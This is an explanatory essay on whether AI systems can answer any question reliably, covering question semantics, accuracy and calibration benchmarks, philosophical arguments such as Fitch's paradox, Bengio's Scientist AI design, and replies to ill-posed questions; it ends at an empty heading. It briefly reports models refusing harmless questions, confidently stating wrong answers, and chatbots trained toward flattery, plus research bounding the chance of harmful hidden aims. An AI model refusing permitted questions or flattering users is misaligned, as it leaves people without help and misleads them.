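# Can an AI Answer Any Question Reliably? The Case in Principle and Its Limits

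## What would it mean for an AI to answer questions reliably?

Question answering is the field of computer science that builds systems to answer questions asked in ordinary language. Early systems covered one narrow subject. BASEBALL, a program from 1961, answered questions about a single season of American League games. The systems most people use now, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, take questions on any subject and nearly always reply. How often they are right varies with the subject, the wording and the system. Whether a better machine could be right every time is a question partly of engineering and partly of logic and philosophy, and the answer depends a good deal on what "right every time" means.

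### Questions and answers

In *Questions in Montague English*, the philosopher Hamblin (1973) proposed that a question presents a choice among its possible answers, each of which is a proposition, a claim that is either true or false. "Who walks?" stands for the set containing "Mary walks", "John walks" and so on for every person. "Is it raining?" stands for a set of two, "it is raining" and "it is not raining". Answering means picking a proposition from the set, and the answer is correct if that proposition is true. Truth has to be a separate requirement because the set also contains false propositions. In *Questions*, a handbook chapter on the logic of questions, Groenendijk and Stokhof observe that someone who asks about the rain wants to know whether it is raining, not merely to hear one of the two possible claims.

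The set of possible answers does not include "I don't know", which may be true but doesn't choose among them. Declining to give a definite answer in this way is called abstention, and much of what follows depends on it.

One weakness of Hamblin's account, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, is that it gives no clear test for which replies belong in the set. For "Who is coming for dinner tonight?", it counts "Paul is coming" as a possible answer but not "Only Paul and Nina are coming", though the second is much more useful to someone setting the table. Anyone who grades answers therefore has to stipulate what counts. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) does this for 6,000 factual questions put to AI systems. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place, it counts "24.8" as correct,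 "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a reply that the system is not certain as no attempt. Some questions have no single right answer because they are confused or assume something false, but most of the problems with reliability also arise for questions without these flaws.

### How a language model comes to answer

The systems named above are language models, which are programs trained to predict text. In the first stage, pretraining, the model goes through an enormous body of writing and predicts each next word or piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the words that actually came next slightly more probable. The model also learns facts this way, since a program that predicts well what follows "The capital of Mongolia is" has in some sense stored the name of the capital. After pretraining alone,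 a model may continue a question with more questions, so developers train it further, on examples of good replies and on scores for its own attempts, until it answers. It writes the answer word by word, usually with some randomness in the choice, so the same question can get different answers on different occasions. Many current models also write out some reasoning before they answer. A system may also use retrieval, which means looking up documents and basing the answer on them. Stored knowledge still matters then because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, a model that misreads an acronym in the question will search for the wrong thing.

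### Four goals

The most ambitious goal for an AI that answers questions is to answer every one correctly. Two measures show how close it comes. Accuracy is the share of all questions that it answers correctly, and coverage is the share to which it gives a definite answer, right or wrong. The goal requires 100% on both.

A more modest request is that the system never say anything false, with abstention allowed. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, state this in its strictest form. On every question the system must either answer correctly or abstain, and if it sometimes answers at random, any answer it has even a tiny chance of giving must be correct. (They call this property "accuracy", which is a different use of the word from the one above.)

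A program that replies "I don't know" to every question never says anything false about the subject. A guarantee against errors therefore has no practical value unless it specifies which questions the system must answer. *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) starts from this example and treats freedom from error and coverage as separate properties. It defines coverage by the set of questions to which the system must give a definite answer. The question is then how large that set can be while every answer remains correct.

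Most users would settle for an even weaker goal, a system that is seldom wrong on the questions people actually ask. The relevant measure is the error rate among answers, the share of definite answers that are wrong, which depends as much on the mix of questions as on the system. A single contrived question that the system fails on rules out the two stricter goals, but it has no noticeable effect on this one if nobody ever asks it. Imamura says that his result concerns the worst case and does not estimate how often deployed systems go wrong.

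The last goal is confidence calibration, which means that the system attaches a probability to each answer and these probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% probability should be right. A calibrated system can still be wrong often, as long as its stated probabilities imply that many errors.

A machine that answered every question correctly and with full confidence would also meet all the other goals, but meeting any one of those would not guarantee that it could answer every question correctly. People often use evidence about one goal to draw conclusions about another. For example, a proof that every machine must fail on some question is of very little use to a hospital estimating next month's error rate, and a very low error rate on ordinary questions does not show that a machine could answer every question.

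### An example with two systems

Suppose two systems receive the same 1,000 questions. System A answers all of them and gets 850 right. System B answers 700, gets 680 right, and abstains on the other 300.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / abstained | 850 / 150 / 0 | 680 / 20 / 300 |
| Coverage | 100% | 70% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 68% |
| Error rate among answers | 15% | 2.9% |
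| Of the questions not answered correctly, share on which it guessed | 100% | 6.25% |

B's error rate is 20 wrong answers out of 700. The bottom row divides the same 20 by 320, the number of questions B did not answer correctly (20 wrong and 300 unanswered).

Which system is better depends on how much harm a mistake does. A gives 170 more right answers than B, but also 130 more wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns none and a wrong answer loses one, A scores 700 and B scores 660. If a wrong answer loses two points, A scores 550 and B scores 640. The two systems tie when the penalty is about 1.3 points, so A is better for low-stakes uses such as a pub quiz, and B is better for questions about drug doses.

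Jackson and colleagues, who work at a firm that tests AI models, subtract one point for each wrong answer in their score, which they scale to run from −100 to 100. They instructed the models to answer only if confident. When they published in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, the score a system would get by abstaining on every question.

The bottom row of the table gives the "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a system failed to answer correctly that got a definite wrong answer. A hallucination is usually a plausible falsehood stated as fact, but this rate counts any definite wrong answer. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, had one of the lower rates, 26%, which is easy to misread as one answer in four being wrong. The model got only 16 questions in 100 right, and 26% of the remaining 84 is about 22, so it gave more wrong answers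 than right ones. The rate describes how a system behaves when it does not have the right answer, and a person reading an answer can't tell whether the system has it.

Scores have risen a great deal since. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a later version of the test that leaves out questions that had become too easy, the highest accuracy is 79%, for Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum effort setting. Its net score of 67 implies about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, so roughly one in eight of its definite answers was wrong. It guessed on more than half of the questions it did not get right, and in that respect it is closer to System A than to System B. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. The next lowest, 8%, is for a small model called LFM3-1.7B, so a low hallucination rate does not show that a model has wide knowledge.

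### How consistency changes the score

All these figures come from counting each question once. Someone who relies on a system every day needs it to be right each time they ask a question, even when the wording changes a little. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this in *Humanity's First Exam*, using questions that people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

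The researchers wrote new questions that needed no expertise, and kept a question only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They wrote variants of each question, changing names, the order of clauses or the layout of the picture but keeping the task the same. Four people tried each original question using only pen and paper, and if fewer than three got it right, the researchers dropped it and its variants. After a further check for ambiguity, they had 544 questions in 136 families of four. They asked each of 18 models every question six times, without search or other tools.

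On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would get all sixteen answers in a family right, with four tries at each of the four versions. The five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The same models, unchanged, all score 100% if only one of the sixteen answers has to be right.

Some drop is inevitable, because one failure in sixteen tries fails the whole family. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, failed on 2.2% of tries. If those failures had been random, it would have passed only about 70% of the families (0.978^16). It passed 92.4%, because its failures were concentrated in a few questions that it missed nearly every time. This concentration raises the score but hurts users, who can't catch such errors by asking again. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions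 that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

Small gaps between models on a single try also grow when whole families are scored. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra to 29.4 points behind. A few of those points come from refusals, which Kelly and colleagues count as failures because they hold that no model should refuse a harmless and simple question. That rule is reasonable for testing whether people get the answers they need, but a test of whether a system avoids falsehoods would have to treat refusals differently.

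Of the 18 models' wrong answers, 73% came from misperceiving an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting objects. (A language model sorted the errors by cause, and a second one, working separately, chose the same cause in 84% of cases.) Longer reasoning helped little with these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its whole-family score from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks. People, by contrast, did best on the pictures and worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. A person's sense of which questions are easy is therefore a poor guide to which ones a model will get wrong.

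The 86% probably understates how reliable these models are in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues picked questions that models had trouble with. There is also no comparable human score. Human volunteers were right 90.8% of the time on the original questions in the final set, but each volunteer answered only one version of a question, and only once rather than sixteen times.

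## What are the arguments that a machine could answer any question?

The models described so far all make mistakes, but that doesn't show that every machine must. For more than three centuries, some philosophers and scientists have argued that every genuine question can be answered, and in several later arguments a computer does the answering. These arguments start from very different premises, and most of them stop short of showing that every question can be answered correctly.

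### Every real question has an answer

In writings from the 1670s and 1680s, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz planned a symbolic language with a sign for every concept and rules for calculating with the signs. Two people who disagreed would write down their claims, say "let us calculate", and find out who was right. He reasoned that all thinking combines simple concepts by fixed rules, and that anyone can apply fixed rules mechanically, so calculation can settle any dispute that reasoning can settle. But reasoning can't settle a dispute that depends on facts neither side knows. Leibniz recognized this, and expected calculation to give only degrees of probability when the evidence was insufficient.

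In 1872 the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond told a meeting of German scientists that science would never explain what matter is or how it comes to think. He summed this up as "ignorabimus", Latin for "we shall not know". The mathematician David Hilbert disagreed. In a lecture in Paris in 1900, he said that mathematicians can settle every definite mathematical problem, either by answering it or by proving that no solution is possible. In Königsberg in 1930 he extended the claim to natural science and ended with "We must know, we shall know". His evidence was mostly that mathematicians had settled hard problems before. For example, they had tried for two thousand years to square the circle with ruler and compass before one of them proved it impossible. Hilbert admitted in 1900 that he had not proved his claim, and within six years of the Königsberg speech Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing had published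 results that rule out a single mechanical method for settling all of mathematics.

Ludwig Wittgenstein reached a similar conclusion from a theory of meaning. In the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), a meaningful statement pictures a possible state of affairs. A question makes sense only if it is about whether such a picture agrees with the world, so any question that someone can ask at all has an answer (proposition 6.5). The argument implies that an answer exists, but not that anyone can find it. For example, a particular oak had a definite number of leaves on 1 May 1500, but nobody counted them. The conclusion also depends on Wittgenstein's strict view of what counts as a question, which excludes asking about the meaning of life.

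In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that either a law of nature forbids a task, or someone with the right knowledge could carry it out. If something else always prevented it, that regularity would itself be a law of nature. He concludes that problems are soluble. This is more useful than Wittgenstein's guarantee because it concerns what people can actually achieve, but it gives no deadline and no limit on how many wrong answers come before the right one. Deutsch also defines a problem as a conflict between ideas. People sometimes resolve such a conflict by discovering that the original question rested on a mistake, which solves the problem without answering the question.

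### A correct table already exists

A list of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each with one right answer, can be filled in 2^1000 ways, roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros. Exactly one of these sets of answers contains no mistakes, and some short program prints it. So a machine that answers every question on the list correctly exists, at least in the mathematical sense, which doesn't require anyone to know which machine it is.

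The argument is valid and applies more widely than it first appears, because all the questions of up to 1,000 characters that anyone could type also form a finite list. This is a textbook point in the theory of computation. Michael Sipser's *Introduction to the Theory of Computation* includes an exercise on whether a program can decide if people will ever find life on Mars. One can, because either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" is right.

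The argument shows that a correct program exists, but gives no way to tell it from the incorrect ones without already knowing the answers. Training searches through possible programs for one that fits the data, but for some problems no search can succeed. Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen published a proof of this in 2022 and explain it in *Mathematical paradoxes unearth the boundaries of AI*. A classical theorem guarantees that if a problem is stable, meaning that small changes in the input make only small changes in the solution, then some neural network solves it accurately and stably. They constructed stable problems for which no algorithm can produce such a network, however much data or computing power it has.

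The obstacle is precision, because an algorithm reads its training data to only a finite number of digits, and in these problems no finite number is enough. "No matter how accurate your data is, you can never get the perfect information," Antun told the University of Cambridge. Whether an algorithm can succeed also depends on how much accuracy the user wants. For any number of digits K above two, there are problems where no algorithm can reliably find a network correct to K digits. For the same problems, an algorithm can find one correct to K − 1 digits but may need an arbitrarily large amount of data, while K − 2 digits require only a modest amount.

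These problems involve continuous quantities, such as reconstructing a medical image from a scanner's measurements. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary questions in English are among the hopeless cases, and Colbrook, Antun and Hansen also built provably stable networks for some kinds of scan. But it does show that a proof that a good network exists doesn't prove that anyone can train it. Someone who argues from existence also has to supply a training method.

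### Whatever a brain can do

Another argument is that a suitable program can answer any question that a human can, because the human brain is a physical system and a computer can simulate any physical system as closely as one likes. Deutsch defended the premise about simulation in 1985 as a principle of physics. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose rejects it. He holds the minority view that mathematical understanding depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate.

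If Penrose is wrong, the conclusion still concerns only what humans can answer, and humans make mistakes even on easy questions like those in *Humanity's First Exam*. A faithful simulation of a person would make the same mistakes. Experts also don't answer questions by thinking alone. A chemist who wants to know the melting point of a new compound has to heat a real sample, whereas a simulated chemist in a simulated laboratory can only read off the melting point that the programmers put in, or one that follows from the physics they put in.

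A computer could run a simulated expert for the equivalent of a thousand years, or run a thousand copies and have them check each other's work. This would let it outperform any living person on questions that more thinking could answer, but it wouldn't help when the necessary evidence is missing.

The argument does shift the burden of proof to anyone who says that a machine could never answer some kind of question. They have to explain why people can't answer it either, or what people have that a machine with instruments and access to the same records would lack.

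### There is always something true to say

Some yes-or-no questions in mathematics can't be answered from the usual axioms. The standard example is the continuum hypothesis, which states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Gödel showed in 1940 that the usual axioms of set theory, called ZFC, can't disprove the hypothesis, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they can't prove it. Both results assume that the axioms don't contradict each other.

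In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) assign each input a set of acceptable outputs and say that a model hallucinates when its output falls outside that set. They assume that every input has at least one acceptable output. For "Is the continuum hypothesis true?", for example, they accept the reply that ZFC can neither prove nor disprove it. If every question has some true and fitting reply, a machine that always gave one would never hallucinate by their definition.

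This does change the goal. On Hamblin's account, the question has two possible answers, that the hypothesis is true and that it is false, and the reply about ZFC gives neither. Gödel thought the hypothesis was either true or false and hoped that new axioms would show which. If he was right, the reply is true and informative but leaves the question open. If the hypothesis has no truth value, as some philosophers hold, the reply corrects the question, and no better reply is possible. In either case, the reply would settle the question by Hilbert's standard of 1900, since he accepted a proof of impossibility.

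If such replies count as answers, it is hard to say which replies shouldn't. "Nobody has established this yet" is a true reply to every open question in science, and a machine could give it without knowing any science. The reply about ZFC is better because it required a proof. Georg Cantor posed the problem in 1878, and until 1963 nobody could say that the axioms leave it open. To give replies like the one about ZFC correctly, a machine would need to prove things that difficult, and the existence of an acceptable reply doesn't help it find one. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that, for some ways of assigning acceptable outputs, every program fails on infinitely many inputs.

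### A machine built to report probabilities

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, and his colleagues propose a specific design, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025). A world model proposes theories that would explain the available data, and an inference machine computes the probability that a given answer to a question is right. They write that, in principle, full training would let it do this for any answer to any question.

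In rough outline, proponents argue that, given the data and a starting weight for each theory, every possible answer has exactly one correct probability. They add that some training objectives reach their best value only when the machine outputs that probability, and that more computing power brings the machine closer to that value. They conclude that, with enough computing power, the machine will give approximately the correct probability for any answer to any question.

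The correct probability comes from Bayes' rule. The weight of a theory after seeing the data is proportional to

P(data | theory) × 2^(−length of the theory in bits),

so a theory that is ten bits longer than an equally good rival gets about a thousandth of the weight. The machine's answer is the average of what all the theories predict, each counted according to its weight. Suppose two theories of equal length fit the data equally well, and one puts the chance that a drug harms a patient at 90% while the other puts it at 10%. The machine should say 50%. Ordinary training can settle on either theory and report its figure with no sign that there was a rival.

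There are far too many theories to average over all of them, so the plan is to train a neural network to approximate the average, using examples that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, whose rules fit on a page although playing it well takes a large network. From the rules, a computer can generate as many practice games as it has time for. The world model could likewise keep generating examples, so computing power would limit how closely the network approximates the right probabilities. How far those probabilities can move away from "don't know" would still depend on the data.

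Most training text consists of what people said, and much of it is false. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, deal with this problem by rewriting the data. A web page that calls the Earth flat becomes the statement that a certain person, on a certain date, wrote that the Earth is flat, which is true whatever the Earth's shape. Only measurements, proofs and the results of running programs go in as plain facts. Training also makes the system estimate the probability that each person's claim is true, treating its truth as one possible explanation of why the person made it. Bengio told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that even a large number of people calling the Earth flat would not convince such a system, because the explanation that they share a false belief fits better with the rest of the data. A user can then ask whether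 something is true rather than, in effect, what a person would say about it.

The training should also give the machine no incentive to slant its answers. Today's chatbots learn partly from people's approval, which can reward flattery. Scientist AI would train on a fixed set of data, and the consequences of its answers would not feed back into the training. The 2026 paper comes from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, and its main theorem limits the probability that training produces a system with harmful aims anyway. That probability is at most the largest share of dangerous systems among systems that score equally well in training, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. Bengio and colleagues prove this inequality and then argue, less formally, that both numbers are small enough for the product to be tiny. Serious harm would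 take many false answers that all fit together, and nothing in the training rewards making them fit.

Even if all this works, the machine would aim for calibrated confidence, which doesn't guarantee correct answers. For example, it would give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, which is right but doesn't help someone predict the toss. The theory also measures the machine against the best probabilities for its data and starting weights, which can differ from the truth. If the data are misleading, even a perfectly trained Scientist AI will be misled, possibly with high confidence. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists one-off honest mistakes among those its safety argument doesn't cover.

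Some parts of the design also don't exist yet. The 2026 paper gives requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, but no algorithm. It assumes that the system will extend the distinction to subjects such as history and psychology, where it will have seen hardly any verified facts, and says that experiments must test this assumption. The 2025 paper concedes that researchers had tried the methods for finding theories only on narrow subjects and short theories. In the 80,000 Hours interview, from April 2026, Bengio expected that the early prototypes would probably not satisfy the mathematical conditions.

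Critics have disputed the premises. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that passive observation can't identify causes. If people who take a vitamin live longer, the vitamin may help them, or healthier people may be more likely to buy it. Finding out requires giving it to some people and not others. On this view, a machine that never acts can't do much science and will fall behind machines that act. The objection is only partly convincing, because the data would include experiments that people had already run, and Bengio and colleagues want the machine to help design new ones. But it does mean that for some questions the machine can at best propose an experiment, which people must run before there is an answer.

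Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, disputes the claim that every answer has exactly one correct probability. The 2025 paper suggested keeping predictions neutral by having the machine imagine a world that its answers don't affect. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that once someone reads the answer, that world is no longer the real one. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors see the reply. An answer of 10% scares them off and an answer of 90% brings in money, so either answer makes itself accurate. The 2026 paper lets the machine account for the effects of its answers, and leaves the choice between self-fulfilling answers to separate code with rules that people can inspect. Heitzig would instead have the machine report a range of probabilities, fixed by a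 rule laid down in advance. Both are sensible ways to keep the machine from steering the founder's future, but neither restores the single correct number that the original argument needs.

### What AI has already solved

The most recent argument is based on AI systems' results. They have begun to answer questions that experts had failed to answer for decades, and the questions they can answer keep getting harder. Proponents conclude that there is no reason to expect this progress to stop.

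In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* A system that only repeated the opinions in its training text would probably have repeated Erdős's conjecture instead of disproving it.

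In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s. The conjecture concerns two formulas that each turn a square grid of numbers into a single number. The determinant adds some products of the entries and subtracts others, and a computer can calculate it quickly even for large grids. The permanent adds all of those products. The proofs establish that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Scott Aaronson (November 2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

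Mathematics is a favourable case, though. The question is exact and everything relevant to the answer follows from the axioms, so a machine with enough time to think never has to measure anything. It can also fail thousands of times before it finds a proof, because proofs can be checked. Few questions in medicine or history are like this. Even the best models also make mistakes with simple pictures, which shows that their success on hard problems doesn't carry over to easy ones as a person's would.

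A list of solved problems also leaves out the failures, so it shows which problems a machine can solve but not how often it fails. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, was still open at the start of December 2026, as Quanta Magazine (December 2026) noted in *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture*. Specialists draw different conclusions from the same run of results. Aaronson wrote in late November that he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off, while fellow complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (December 2026), in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, still doesn't expect one in his lifetime.

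### Could someone know every truth?

Hilbert and Deutsch were optimists about problems that people actually work on. A more sweeping claim is that every truth could be known by someone. Several philosophical theories depend on this claim, including Michael Dummett's view that any truth is verifiable (Brogaard and Salerno 2025, *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability*). In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published a proof that the claim leads to an absurd conclusion, that every truth is actually known by someone at some time.

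The proof takes only a few steps. "Someone" can be a person or a machine, at any time.

1. Suppose there is a truth that nobody ever knows. Perhaps the number of hairs on Hilbert's head at noon on 1 January 1900 was even, and nobody ever finds out. Call the statement that the number was even p.
2. Then the longer statement "p, and nobody ever knows that p" is true as well.
3. If it is possible to know any truth, it is possible for someone to know this longer statement.
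4. Anyone who knew it would know both halves. In particular, they would know that p.
5. Only truths can be known, so the other half would have to be true, and nobody would ever know that p.
6. This is a contradiction, so it is not possible for anyone to know the longer statement.
7. Therefore, if it is possible to know every truth, there can be no truth that nobody ever knows.

If Kp means "someone at some time knows that p", then K(p ∧ ¬Kp) implies both Kp and ¬Kp, which is a contradiction. So nobody can know that p is true and that nobody ever knows it. Since there surely are truths that nobody will ever know, some truths must be impossible to know.

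Robert Nozick denied that someone who knows two things together always knows each of them. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Timothy Williamson has shown that versions of the paradox don't need this assumption, and related paradoxes arise for rational belief, which can be false. The better-known replies accept the proof and change the claim it refutes.

Neil Tennant, in *The Taming of the True* (1997), restricts the claim to truths that a person could know without contradiction. This excludes "p, and nobody ever knows that p" but keeps p itself, along with nearly everything anyone would want to ask. Critics find the restriction suspiciously convenient because it removes exactly the cases that cause trouble. Dorothy Edgington gave a different reply in 1985, based on the difference between what happens and what might have happened. Someone who counted Hilbert's hairs,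 in a course of events that never happened, could know that if nobody had counted, the number would still have been even and nobody would have known it. So it is possible to know about our unknown truth, but only from a situation in which it is known. Williamson objected that a person in a merely possible situation has no way to single out our situation as the one they are thinking about.

Fitch's proof doesn't produce any question that a machine must get wrong. Suppose someone asks whether the number of hairs was even, and the machine can find out that it was, so it answers "yes". If the next question is whether the number was even and nobody ever knows it, the machine can correctly answer "no", because it now knows the number was even. The proof does show that no machine can know every truth if there are some that nobody ever looks into.

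## What should a system do with a question that has no right answer?

Wittgenstein's claim that every question has an answer covers only questions that make sense. People also ask ill-posed questions, which have no single right answer because they are confused, ambiguous, vague or based on a false assumption. By contrast, the question of how many leaves an oak had in 1500 has a right answer, but nobody can find it. More knowledge or computing power won't produce a right answer to an ill-posed question, but a system can still reply to it well or badly.

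### What a question takes for granted

In *The Logic of Questions and Answers* (1976), Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel begin with direct answers, the replies that give exactly what a question asks for and no more. A question presupposes a statement if no direct answer can be true unless that statement is true. When there is a finite list of direct answers, A₁ to Aₙ, the presupposition is simply

A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ,

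because a true direct answer exists exactly when at least one item on the list is true.

"Have you stopped smoking?" has two direct answers, "I used to smoke and no longer do" and "I used to smoke and still do". Joining them with "or" gives a statement equivalent to "I used to smoke", which is what the question presupposes. Someone who never smoked can't truthfully give either answer. "Is it raining?" always has a true answer, because "it is raining or it is not raining" is true whatever the weather. Belnap and Steel call a question safe if logic alone guarantees that it has a true direct answer, and risky otherwise. Most useful questions are risky, and even "Who wrote this?" presupposes that somebody did. Adding "I never smoked" to the permitted answers makes the first question safe, which is why form designers include a "not applicable" box.

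Philosophers disagree about what happens when a presupposition is false. The standard example is "The present King of France is bald", which is about a country that has no king. In *On Denoting* (1905), Bertrand Russell analysed it as three claims: there is a King of France, there is only one, and he is bald. In symbols,

∃x (Kx ∧ ∀y (Ky → y = x) ∧ Bx).

The first claim is false, so the whole statement is false. On this analysis, the correct answer to "Is the present King of France bald?" is "no", as long as "no" means "those three claims aren't all true" and not "there is a king, and he has hair".

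P. F. Strawson objected in *On Referring* (1950) that nobody would call the statement false. A listener would point out that France has no king, and whether he is bald wouldn't come up. Strawson concluded that the speaker has said nothing true or false. He later conceded that reactions vary. If someone says that the King of France visited an exhibition yesterday, most people will call that false, perhaps because they take it as a claim about the exhibition.

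The dispute makes little difference to what a system should say. If someone asks what colour the king's hair is, every direct answer names a colour, and none is true on either view. On the yes-or-no question, a grader who followed Russell would accept "no", but one who followed Strawson wouldn't. Both philosophers would agree, though, that the helpful reply is that France has no king. A bare "no" could leave the person who asked believing that it has one, so a system can mislead people without saying anything false.

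### How questions go wrong

"What colour is justice?" is a category mistake because it applies a property to the wrong kind of thing. Some philosophers think such sentences are meaningless. Ofra Magidor argues in *Category Mistakes* (2013) that they are meaningful but go wrong because of a false presupposition, in this case that justice has a colour. The mistake is harder to notice when the property is familiar. Before 1905, a physicist could ask whether two distant events happened at the same moment and expect a plain yes or no. According to Einstein's theory of relativity, the answer depends on how the observer is moving, so the question has more than one right answer. It has an exact answer once someone specifies the observer.

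People often make false presuppositions in ordinary conversation, usually without noticing. Someone who asks whether personality comes from genes or upbringing may be assuming that it can't come from both. An ambiguous question has a different fault, because it can be read as two or more clear questions. "Is the bank open?" could be about any of several branches, today or on Sunday.

Vague questions are harder to classify. Nobody can say at what exact second a particular person became an adult, and many philosophers hold that there was no such second. Kit Fine proposed in 1975 that a vague statement is true if it comes out true wherever one reasonably draws the line. On his account, it is true that the person became an adult at some second, but this isn't true of any particular second. Timothy Williamson argues in *Vagueness* (1994) that the boundary is sharp, because otherwise some statements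 would be neither true nor false, and he thinks the logical principle that rules this out is too important to give up. In his view the question has an answer, but nobody can ever know it, because the boundary depends on how people use the word "adult". If they had used it very slightly differently, the boundary would have moved without anyone noticing, so anyone who named the right second would be right by luck. On either view, a machine has no good reason to name one second rather than another, but it can still say what the legal age is and which changes come gradually.

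Some questions defeat themselves. Consider "Is the correct answer to this question 'no'?" If the correct answer is "yes", then the correct answer is "no". If it is "no", then the reply should have been "yes". With "yes" as the last word instead of "no", both replies work, and nothing favours one over the other. (Logicians have used a similar trick to construct clear questions that do have right answers but that no single program can always get right.)

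People disagree about whether questions of value have right answers. Suppose someone asks whether it is wrong to eat meat. Moral realists think this has a true answer, as questions of fact do. A. J. Ayer thought moral statements express attitudes and are neither true nor false. J. L. Mackie thought they claim to describe objective values and that, since there are none, nothing is really wrong. Relativists think the answer varies with the standards of a society or a person. So a system can't decide whether the question is ill-posed without taking a side in moral philosophy. But it can separate the factual parts, such as how much pain a fish can feel, and explain what follows from them on each of the main moral views.

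### Why a confused question seems meaningful

People are rarely satisfied when told that a question is meaningless, because it still seems to mean something. In his 2008 essay *Righting a Wrong Question*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, suggested that they ask where that impression comes from. Instead of "Why was I born as myself rather than as someone else?", which may have no answer, a person can ask "Why do I think I was born as myself rather than as someone else?" This second question must have an answer, because the thought has causes even if it makes no sense.

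The causes of a thought may or may not include the thing it is about. The explanation for why people believe there is a moon includes the moon. But the explanation for why people wonder about being born as someone else may involve only the imagination. People can picture waking up in another person's life about as easily as waking up in another house, and that is enough to make the question seem reasonable.

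The old puzzle about whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it is similar. Two people can agree that the air vibrates and that nobody hears it, and still feel that something remains to be settled. They feel this because the word "sound" ordinarily covers both the vibration and the experience of hearing it, which nearly always occur together. A reply that explains this is more satisfying than "it depends what you mean". But Yudkowsky's method doesn't prove that a question is confused, because people can usually make up a plausible story about why someone finds a perfectly good question interesting.

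### Four questions and their best replies

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why Einstein failed mathematics at school. A bad reply would be that strict teaching didn't suit him. The best reply is that he didn't fail, and had taught himself calculus by about fifteen. It can also mention a likely source of the story, which is that at sixteen he failed the general part of the entrance examination for the polytechnic in Zurich, although he did very well in mathematics and physics. In *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, Davis (2021) recommends also clearing up the confusion in this way wherever possible. When someone asks what colour the boots are in a photograph that shows no boots, his model reply is that they are black sandals, which corrects the mistake and also gives the colour.

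The next example comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). A vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give her. A bad reply assumes that the dog weighs 20 kg and says 100 mg. The best reply asks what the dog weighs and explains that the dose in milligrams is five times her weight in kilograms. It also points out that 5 mg per kilogram is more than vets usually prescribe, so the owner may have misread the dose and should check the label or call the vet before giving it.

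Paris has about 2.1 million people in the city proper and about 11 million in the whole built-up area. A reply that gives only the first figure is correct on one reading of the question, but it will mislead someone comparing Paris with London, whose usual figure covers a much larger area than the city of Paris. The best reply gives both figures and the area each covers. This is better than asking which was meant, because the second figure adds only a few words. Asking makes more sense when the question has many readings or when a mistake could hurt someone.

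Suppose a manager asks for the tensile strength of the marketing budget at a 4% churn rate. Tensile strength is how hard one can pull on a material before it breaks, and churn is the share of customers who leave. A bad reply would be to invent a formula and answer 7.2. The best reply is to decline to give a number, say that budgets don't have a tensile strength, and ask what the manager is trying to decide. Perhaps the manager wants to know how far the company could cut the budget before sales suffered. The system can suggest that question, but it shouldn't answer it as though the manager had asked it.

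### Does a correction count as an answer?

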